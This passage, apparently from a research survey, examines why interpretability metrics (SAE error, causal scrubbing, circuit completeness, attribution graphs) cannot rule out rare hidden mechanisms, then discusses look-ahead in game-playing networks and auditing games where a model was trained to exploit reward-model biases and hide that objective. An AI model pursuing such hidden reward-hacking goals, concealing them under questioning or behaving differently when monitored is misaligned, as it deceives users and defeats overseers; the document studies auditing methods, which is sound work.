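Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats for the intact model, 2.3 with the SAE and 12.0 with the layer set to zero. The SAE then recovers 9.7 of a possible 10 nats, or 97%. But this is an easy test, because setting the whole layer to zero makes the model worse than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. The SAE still raises the loss by 0.3 nats, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than the intact model does.

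Even a small drop in performance from inserting an SAE can represent a great deal of capability. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet inserting it at that single layer left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

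Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If an SAE changes the probabilities of other tokens but not that one, the loss stays the same. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the model's full set of probabilities with and without the SAE.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Many language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. These can be almost the same regardless of the input text, and they give attention heads a position to attend to when there is no relevant information to retrieve. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these activations cause a single direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

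An SAE can get a nearly perfect score by reproducing that one direction. If the direction holds 99.9% of the variance, and the SAE reproduces it exactly but misses a third of everything else, only about 0.03% of the total variance is unexplained. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models, the SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction. The problem is smaller for many published SAEs because their makers rescale the activations first, though for Google's Gemma Scope 2 the unexplained fraction still roughly doubles when the dominant direction is left out.

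The same direction distorts judgements about which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they switched each one off, then looked for the same features in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many different groups of features can add up to the dominant direction, and each training run learns a different group. The features in a group partly cancel one another, so switching one off removes some of that cancellation and makes the feature look important. An auditor with time to read only the 50 top-ranked features would mostly be reading features specific to one training run.

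Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards fixed this. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. The fix helped much less with the dark matter, as the error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models tested.

### What the error contains

Larger SAEs have smaller errors, but perhaps only up to a point. When Gao and colleagues plotted error against size, the curve fitted much better if they included a constant for error that remains at any size. For an SAE that uses 32 features at a time, their formula levels off at about 20% of the variance, however many features the SAE has to choose from. A similar fit for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B puts the unexplained share at about 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 18.6% for an unlimited number. Shi and colleagues caution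 that these limits are extrapolations. No one has proved that they hold for much larger SAEs or for other methods.

The Gemma fit comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which examines the error directly. The researchers ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on 300 passages of text and recorded about 247,000 activations and their errors. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of these cases to predict each error from its activation, then tested it on the rest. In this formula, every predicted number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

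The formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself. It would have failed if the errors were random noise. Engels and colleagues summarise these results as over 90% of the length and about half of the error. The "half" is loose because it averages a score equally over the components of the error vector, however much each one varies.

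They explain the pattern by dividing the error into three parts: features the SAE has not learned, dense structure that would take too many directions to describe, and inaccuracy the SAE itself introduces, for example by getting a feature's strength wrong. Unlearned features should be linearly predictable and become fewer as SAEs grow. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error did shrink in larger SAEs. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features did not change.

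Nonlinear error therefore seems to contain few features that a bigger SAE would find. To check this, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. These SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the predictable part, and the features from the nonlinear part were somewhat harder to label. The differences are modest, and the division into three parts remains a hypothesis. There is clearer evidence that both parts affect what the model does, because adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

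The size of a small SAE's error on a token predicted the size of a larger SAE's error on the same token well. If an auditor finds nothing with one SAE and repeats the search with a larger one, both searches will therefore miss much of the same information.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. First, they kept the SAE's feature directions but used a slower algorithm to choose which features to activate and how strongly. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Second, they tried to predict the error from SAEs on the components that feed into the layer. These SAEs accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues suggest changing the design of SAEs, perhaps by adding a separate channel for dense structure, instead of only making them bigger.

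### Size and importance

A small error can still matter if it lies in a direction that later layers use. The interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 by replacing activations with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. As Engels and colleagues recount, the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more. In later experiments, this gap disappeared when researchers replaced the random errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes, but they still damage the model's predictions.

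The share of variance that part of a representation holds can be a very poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that small part for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in 5% of trials. The experiment did not test an SAE. It used a company's private models, and nobody is known to have repeated it. But if the result is typical, a method could explain 93% of the variance in a concept's representation and miss most of what the model does with the concept.

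SAEs can also devote many features to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. In one network, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text, yet an ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to it. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two.

### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

If a score measures how well an SAE has uncovered what a network learned, it should fall sharply for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features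 per SAE. They then tested how well each label predicted where its feature was active.

In many settings, label scores and SAE reconstruction quality were about as good for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Label scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, where the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. Loss recovered didn't help with the comparison, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

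A likely explanation is that text itself contains many things that each appear rarely, and that a random network preserves this structure. Most features from the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not measure abstractness. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found that SAEs recovered far more of the board state from trained networks than from random ones.

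Variance explained has a similar weakness on trained networks. When Korznikov and colleagues kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values, it still explained 79% of the variance in a real model, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

### Why an average cannot exclude a rare mechanism

Suppose a model has a mechanism that operates on one token in 10 million, and an SAE misses it entirely. Suppose also that the omission raises the loss by 5 nats wherever the mechanism operates. That is a drastic change, since the token the model would have produced gets less than a hundredth of its proper probability. But the average loss rises by only 5/10,000,000, or 0.0000005 nats. In the earlier example, with losses of 12.0, 2.3 and 2.0, this would lower the score of 97% by 0.000005 percentage points. The SAE in that example was already adding 0.3 nats to the average loss, which is 600,000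 times the increase from missing the mechanism.

A test on a million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing a mechanism that runs on one token in ten million. A model that produces a billion tokens a day would run that mechanism about 100 times a day. Even if an SAE had perfectly reconstructed all 247,000 activations in the study of Gemma and Llama, the failure rate could still be as high as one token in 82,000 by the rule of three. That limit is too optimistic because the tokens came from only 300 passages.

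Variance unexplained is also an average, so it hides a rare mechanism in the same way. Reporting the largest error on any token would be better if the test included a case where the mechanism was active, but with current SAEs that error would be one of many large ones. As with backdoors and the proofs about the small transformer, to rule out the mechanism, the unexplained remainder would have to be smaller than the mechanism's own contribution. For a rare mechanism, that means explaining practically everything.

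### Causal scrubbing

The scores above are for descriptions of activations, but explanations of how a model computes something can also be scored. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what each part represents. It then simultaneously makes every change that should not affect performance if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the performance remains.

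For example, a hypothesis might be that one part of a network only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If so, when the network runs on 5, 6, 7, giving that part the activation it had on 8, 0, 4 should not change the network's behavior, because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. Any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its activation from a random input.

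Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether parentheses are balanced. An explanation that covered some of the mechanism in detail recovered 88% of the performance. The most detailed explanation recovered 72%, because more specific claims allow more swaps and can be wrong in more ways. The team also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. That account recovered only 35% in a two-layer model, but 86% after the team let information flow along several more paths.

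If an explanation scored 100%, removing everything it leaves out would not lower the network's average performance on the test data. That is strong evidence for the explanation, but something important could still be missing. A network may have a rule of thumb and a second part that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. An explanation that omits the second part can make the rule look more effective than it is, which may offset the drop in score from another omission. The method also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If a model checks whether anyone is monitoring it, and someone is monitoring it on every test input, leaving the check out of the explanation does not lower the score.

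Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research partly because of the poor scores. He thought nobody had very faithfully explained anything in a model larger than a toy, and that other researchers had neglected the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A commenter replied that people had used it several times since, and that existing explanations of how small networks do clock arithmetic had held up well.

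### Complete circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". They found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. They asked whether the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, whether it contains every head the model uses for the task, and whether it contains any head it does not need.

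Matching the model's performance does not make a circuit complete. Suppose two heads do the same job and the circuit includes only one of them. The circuit will work perfectly, and nobody will notice the other head. To catch such backups, researchers remove the same set of components, *K*, from both the circuit *C* and the full model *M*, and compare how well each then performs. As *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* sets out, the score is

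|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

where *F* is performance on the task. If *K* is the head that the circuit includes, the circuit now fails while the model carries on with its backup, and the difference exposes the omission. A complete circuit has a small difference for every possible *K*. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices of *K*, so in practice researchers try only some of them. Wang and colleagues reported that their tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in it.

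*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for backups more directly by combining two kinds of experiment. Disrupting one of two interchangeable heads has no effect, because the other takes over, but if both are disrupted first, restoring either one brings the behaviour back. When both heads are necessary, disrupting either one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Heads whose contributions add up have an effect in both experiments.

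A perfect completeness score would rule out unnoticed backups for this task on prompts like those tested, but it would not show what the other 118 heads do with other text. To use completeness as evidence about the whole model, researchers would need a complete circuit for everything the model does, including things nobody has thought to test.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features influence one another as a model produces a particular token. To build them in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network similar to an SAE to imitate the model's MLP layers, using up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model. When they replaced the MLP layers with this network, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

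For each prompt they study, the researchers add the imitation's errors back in so that the output matches exactly. These errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. The graph therefore shows what an error affects but not what caused it, so an explanation traced backwards from an output stops when it reaches an error node.

Shi and colleagues compare two scores for these graphs. The completeness score is the share of influence, measured one step at a time, that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error. For the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 80% and the replacement score was only 61%. These figures are consistent, since the average path had 2.3 steps and 0.8 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.6. An older version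 with a separate imitation for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 78%, but its paths averaged 3.7 steps and its replacement score was 37%. Errors compound along a path, much as they did in the proofs about small networks, so a long chain of reasoning is harder to explain than a short one.

People call all of these percentages "dark matter", but none of them measures unexplained variance. Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

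A graph with no error nodes would account for everything the MLP layers contributed on one prompt, but it would not explain why each attention head attended where it did. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" appears to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out. They also warn that a model rebuilt to give the same output may not use the same mechanisms. They test this by altering a feature and checking whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally match, with some exceptions.

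### Accounting for every weight

All of these scores depend on running the model on chosen inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so they must contain any rare mechanism, even one that no test triggers. Explaining every weight might therefore rule out mechanisms that no average score could reveal.

Parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research introduced in 2025 and tested on toy models, splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Training favours simple components and a split in which each input needs only a few of them. If the sum is exact, the decomposition has no dark matter in the sense of missing weights.

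But it is easy to make the components sum exactly to the network's weights, because one component can hold whatever the others leave out. An exact sum would guarantee that the weights of a hidden mechanism are in some component, though not that anyone could recognise them. If no training input uses the mechanism, the method has no reason to give it a separate component, and its weights may end up inside a component with a harmless purpose or in one that no known input needs. The second case would be useful to an auditor, who could delete the component and see whether anything of value is lost.

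In 2025, OpenAI instead trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each unit has only a few connections, which makes the network much easier to understand. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were small enough for a person to trace connection by connection.

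If people understood every connection in a sparsely connected model, they could rule out a rare mechanism by inspection, much as a programmer can check a short program for a secret password. So far they have read circuits only for selected tasks, and the rest of the network remains unread even when the score on those tasks is perfect. Sparsely connected models also need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. To get this kind of assurance, a developer would have to train the model to be sparse from the start, or show that a sparse copy of an existing model reproduces all of its mechanisms, including those that almost never operate.

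## Game-playing networks said to work without search

Chess is a good place to study claims that a network lacks a mechanism, because people have written chess search programs for decades and know what search looks like. The program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and compares the positions it reaches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play without doing this. They first published the work as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a title that readers could take to mean that no search happens even inside the network, which is more than the paper claims.

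The researchers took 10 million chess games played by people and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. The network learned to reproduce these 15 billion estimates. To play, a program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one. In fast games on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

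Ruoss and colleagues claim that their program uses no explicit search while it plays. Anyone can check this by reading the program, and it is true with one small exception. When the network and Stockfish both gave each of the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest, because the network tended to switch back and forth between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, and they do not claim that the network itself never searches. Networks with 16 layers solved more puzzles than shallower ones with the same number of weights, but extra layers would also help a network that only recognises complicated patterns.

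### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a different network, the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. Leela normally combines this network with an external search, but in this study the search was switched off and the network chose a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

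Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a much smaller network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve the latter. About 22,500 (2.5%) remained. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

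If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position that differed by one piece, chosen so that the winning move no longer worked but the small network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original position while overwriting one square's activations with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability Leela gives to the correct move. In the tenth layer, overwriting the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

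One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

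These results show that a network can play without external search and still look ahead internally, but they do not show that the network of Ruoss and colleagues does so. Jenner and colleagues consider it possible, since the two networks are similar in design and strength, but they did not test it. Results may not carry over even from one Leela network to another. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a newer Leela network further, notes that the findings it draws on come from a smaller one.

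Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead in Leela as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance. The result depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in the twelfth layer has a strong effect when the opponent captures the piece that just moved, but no single head does when the three moves land on three different squares. An auditor who had started with puzzles of the second kind could have checked every head in turn and reported that none was involved in look-ahead.

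Jenner and colleagues had left out puzzles that Leela fails because they saw no reason to expect the right moves inside the network if it did not play them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such failures and found 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's middle layers favours the winning move but the final output does not. Nearly half end in checkmate. They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. The last layers seem to override the answer because they are biased towards safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Leela's failure to play a checkmate in two is therefore not enough to show that it can't look ahead.

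### Plans in a box-pushing game

"Without search" and "model-free" both describe what engineers left out of a program. A model-free agent learns by trial and error, without a built-in model of its environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

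Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent started on a short route, found it blocked and formed a longer one. They also report that altering these internal plans changes what the agent does.

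A recurrent network that plays Sokoban can carry a plan from one turn to the next, so it can look further ahead than a single pass allows. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

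*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of how the agent builds its plans. The paper identifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as storing future moves. Each channel holds one number per square. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier turns reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative values into a path, and these spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over.

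This is one of the most complete accounts of planning in a trained network, but the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so it is much stronger evidence that the agent plans than that it does nothing else.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose each word in turn and find a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

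Anthropic's researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or their tools had missed the plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). The 14-billion-weight model in the open-weight Qwen-3 family does both in a simple case, representing "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the final rhyme often changed too, but the new second line led up to that rhyme no better than the original line did. They conclude that these models, which have up to 14 billion weights,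 do little backward planning in couplets. However, they acknowledge that their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and the results looked more like planning in larger models.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports the strongest null result on rhymes, from a comparison of three families of open-weight models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui overwrote the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. At the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, 63% of second lines switched to the new rhyme. In every other model almost none did, although overwriting the last word of the first line worked well. Those models seem to take the rhyme directly from that word and not use the information at the line break.

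This null result is fairly convincing because the same intervention worked in Gemma, and at a different place in the other models, so the method can detect an effect. The researchers also found where the rhyme comes from. The main weakness is that each result rests on only five pairs of prompts.

Ma and Rui also found that replacing the output of any single attention head in Gemma had no measurable effect. Replacing the three heads that attend most strongly to the rhyme word had almost no effect either, but when they replaced five heads at once, 46% of second lines switched rhyme. As with backup heads, testing components one by one had missed a mechanism that several of them share.

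Cruz found a similar conflict between methods in Leela. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, but overwriting the squares involved had little effect. Cruz suggests that Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way the intervention misses. Ma and Rui took the same pair of results to mean that the information goes unused. Their reading is better supported because they had tested an alternative explanation of the behaviour.

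### A board that linear probes could not find

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that probes could recover the board from the network's activations. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

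Nonlinear probes predicted well whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

A year later, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used linear probes to predict whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that accuracy with these labels exceeds 99% from the fourth layer onwards.

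Algebra shows why the labels matter. Let *m* be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the network stores both numbers, and a linear probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *c* and answers "black" when the result is positive and "white" when it is negative. To classify black pieces correctly in both cases, the probe needs *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. To classify white pieces correctly in both cases, it needs *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which gives *c* < 0. No linear probe can meet both conditions on *c*, even though the network stores enough information to determine the colour. A nonlinear probe can determine it by multiplying *m* by *t*.

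The original linear probes correctly showed that no weighted sum of the activations gives a piece's colour, but it was a mistake to infer that the board had no linear representation at all. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, their failure might have looked like evidence that the network had no internal board.

A failed probe is evidence about one label, one type of formula and one place in the network. It can support the claim that a later component cannot get that label by reading the activations there linearly. Any broader claim requires knowing the probe's sensitivity, which depends on whether researchers have guessed which descriptions the network uses. In Othello there were only a few natural descriptions to try. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models trained on chess, and by then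 researchers knew which labels to use. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a network might represent a plan to deceive its operators.

Jenner and colleagues also had to guess well what form their probe should take. It compares pairs of squares, starting from the one where the first move lands, a form they copied from the attention head they had already found. If they hadn't found that head first, they might have tried a different probe and got a null result.

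### What "no internal search" could mean

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a demanding definition of an optimiser. The system must search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective, and it must represent that objective explicitly. Such a search requires several candidates, a way to score them, and a choice that depends on the scores.

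Look-ahead of fixed depth requires less than full search. A network could follow one promising line for three moves, use what it finds to choose the first move, and never consider another line. Jenner and colleagues say that they tested only for this and did not check whether Leela compares lines. Cruz tested for comparison using positions with two good first moves. Disrupting the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares lines. Neither paper identifies an explicit objective. The Sokoban agent comes closer to full search, since competing paths inhibit one another until the strongest wins. Whether a path's strength counts as an explicitly represented objective is partly a matter of definition.

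A network could also choose moves with many heuristics, which are rules that go directly from features of the present position to a move. These can be hard to distinguish from look-ahead, because a sufficiently detailed rule can account for what happens two moves later. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. But separate memorised rules don't easily explain some of the evidence. The same attention head handles the third, fifth and seventh moves when the squares involved follow the same pattern. Leela also has heads that follow the way a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Leela seems to be computing what the piece would do from that square.

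### Experiments that would support absence

Each meaning of "no search" calls for different evidence:

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The program runs no search outside the network | The code shows that it rates only the moves available now and never explores what follows |
| The network does not look ahead to a given depth | Disrupting information about moves up to that depth has less than a stated effect, in positions that call for look-ahead |
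| The network does not search among candidates | Making a rejected line much better or worse does not change the choice, as long as the present position gives no other clue to the change |
| The network uses only heuristics | A stated set of heuristics predicts its choices, even where look-ahead would choose differently, and accounts for nearly all of its computation |

It is easy to establish that a program runs no search algorithm, but harder to show that its network does not look ahead internally. Researchers would first have to show that their method detects look-ahead in a network known to do it. Leela could serve as that test for other chess networks, but only if they store future moves in a similar way. Jenner and colleagues expected Leela to store information about a move at the squares involved, because it calculates each move's score from those two squares. The network of Ruoss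 and colleagues takes a position and one candidate move as a string of text, and returns a chance of winning. There is less reason to expect this network to store future moves at their squares, so the same experiment could find nothing there even if the network looks ahead.

The experiment on rejected lines also needs carefully chosen positions. If changing the rejected line also makes the present position look different, a heuristic could respond to that difference, and the experiment would falsely suggest search. A null result would not rule out that the network follows a single line forwards, but it would be evidence against search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because a system that ignores how good the alternatives are is not choosing between them by score.

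The claim about heuristics is the hardest to justify, because it requires an account of nearly everything the network does. Some such claims may be true. Sandmann and colleagues cite work showing that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics instead of one general method. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) makes a similar claim about a language model trained by trial and error to play noughts and crosses. The model writes out plans several moves long and chooses the best move, yet it miscounts the pieces in the same passage. The paper considers this consistent with the model relying on features of the prompt instead of searching internally from an accurate representation of the board.

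The miscounting is weak evidence, because a model can describe a board wrongly while representing it correctly, just as Leela can find a checkmate and then play something else. The paper relies on reading the model's internals to settle the question. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so researchers could at least test a proposed set of heuristics on all of them, for any one way of wording the prompt. In chess they would have to test a sample.

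## Two auditing games with planted properties

Leela is a useful test for methods that detect look-ahead because researchers have good evidence that it looks ahead. They have no comparable model that everyone agrees has a hidden goal, so to test methods that search for hidden goals, they have to build one. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have some property, and a blue team investigates it without knowing what the property is. The red team can judge whether the investigation succeeded because it knows the property.

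*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed these games as a way to test audits. Marks told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, that before claiming a model has no hidden goals, a developer could give it to the people who are best at finding them. If they found nothing, that would "provide some assurance". The strength of that assurance depends on how likely their search would be to find a hidden goal if the model had one.

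### The planted objective

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The scores are imperfect, so a language model can sometimes earn a higher score by exploiting the reward model's errors than by giving a better answer. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude whose goal was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

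The team made up the errors, which included a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suits the dish, and a preference for a style of variable name that Python programmers normally avoid. Bordoloi (2025) reports in *Rogue AI on the Loose* that the team taught the model about 52 such biases, trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five for testing.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages. They trained it first on artificial documents that describe the biases, then to prefer answers that exploit them, and finally to keep its objective secret under questioning. Secrecy fits the objective because one of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect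 a model's behaviour.

The five held-back biases help show whether training planted a common goal or just 47 separate habits. A model with only separate habits would have no reason to exploit a bias it had only read about. In the replication, training made the model exploit the held-back biases more often, as well as the others. Another version, trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, did not extend the behaviour to the held-back biases. An auditor who reported that this version had no overall objective might have been right, even though its makers had tried to plant one.

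### Four teams and their access

Four blue teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access, so it could only send the model prompts and read the replies. It failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat. In a real audit, this null result could have led the developer to claim falsely that the model lacked such an objective.

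The game shows that this kind of access can be enough, but it is weaker evidence about how much access matters. Only one of the four teams had restricted access. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for other reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. That team lacked both weights and data, so the comparison cannot show which of the two it needed.

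Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success in the game relied heavily on the samples of training data. These included documents that described the biases in plain language, so a team that searched the data could read about the errors the model had learned to exploit. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might not include any documents describing it.

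The teams also had clues from inside the model. Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to find features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even on innocent questions. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original SAE had been trained on the artificial documents. They repeated the analysis with a standard SAE that had not been trained on them, and found one feature that was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding a needless decimal point. The same feature was active on the documents about the biases, but in the original Llama it was active mainly on technical and scientific text. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

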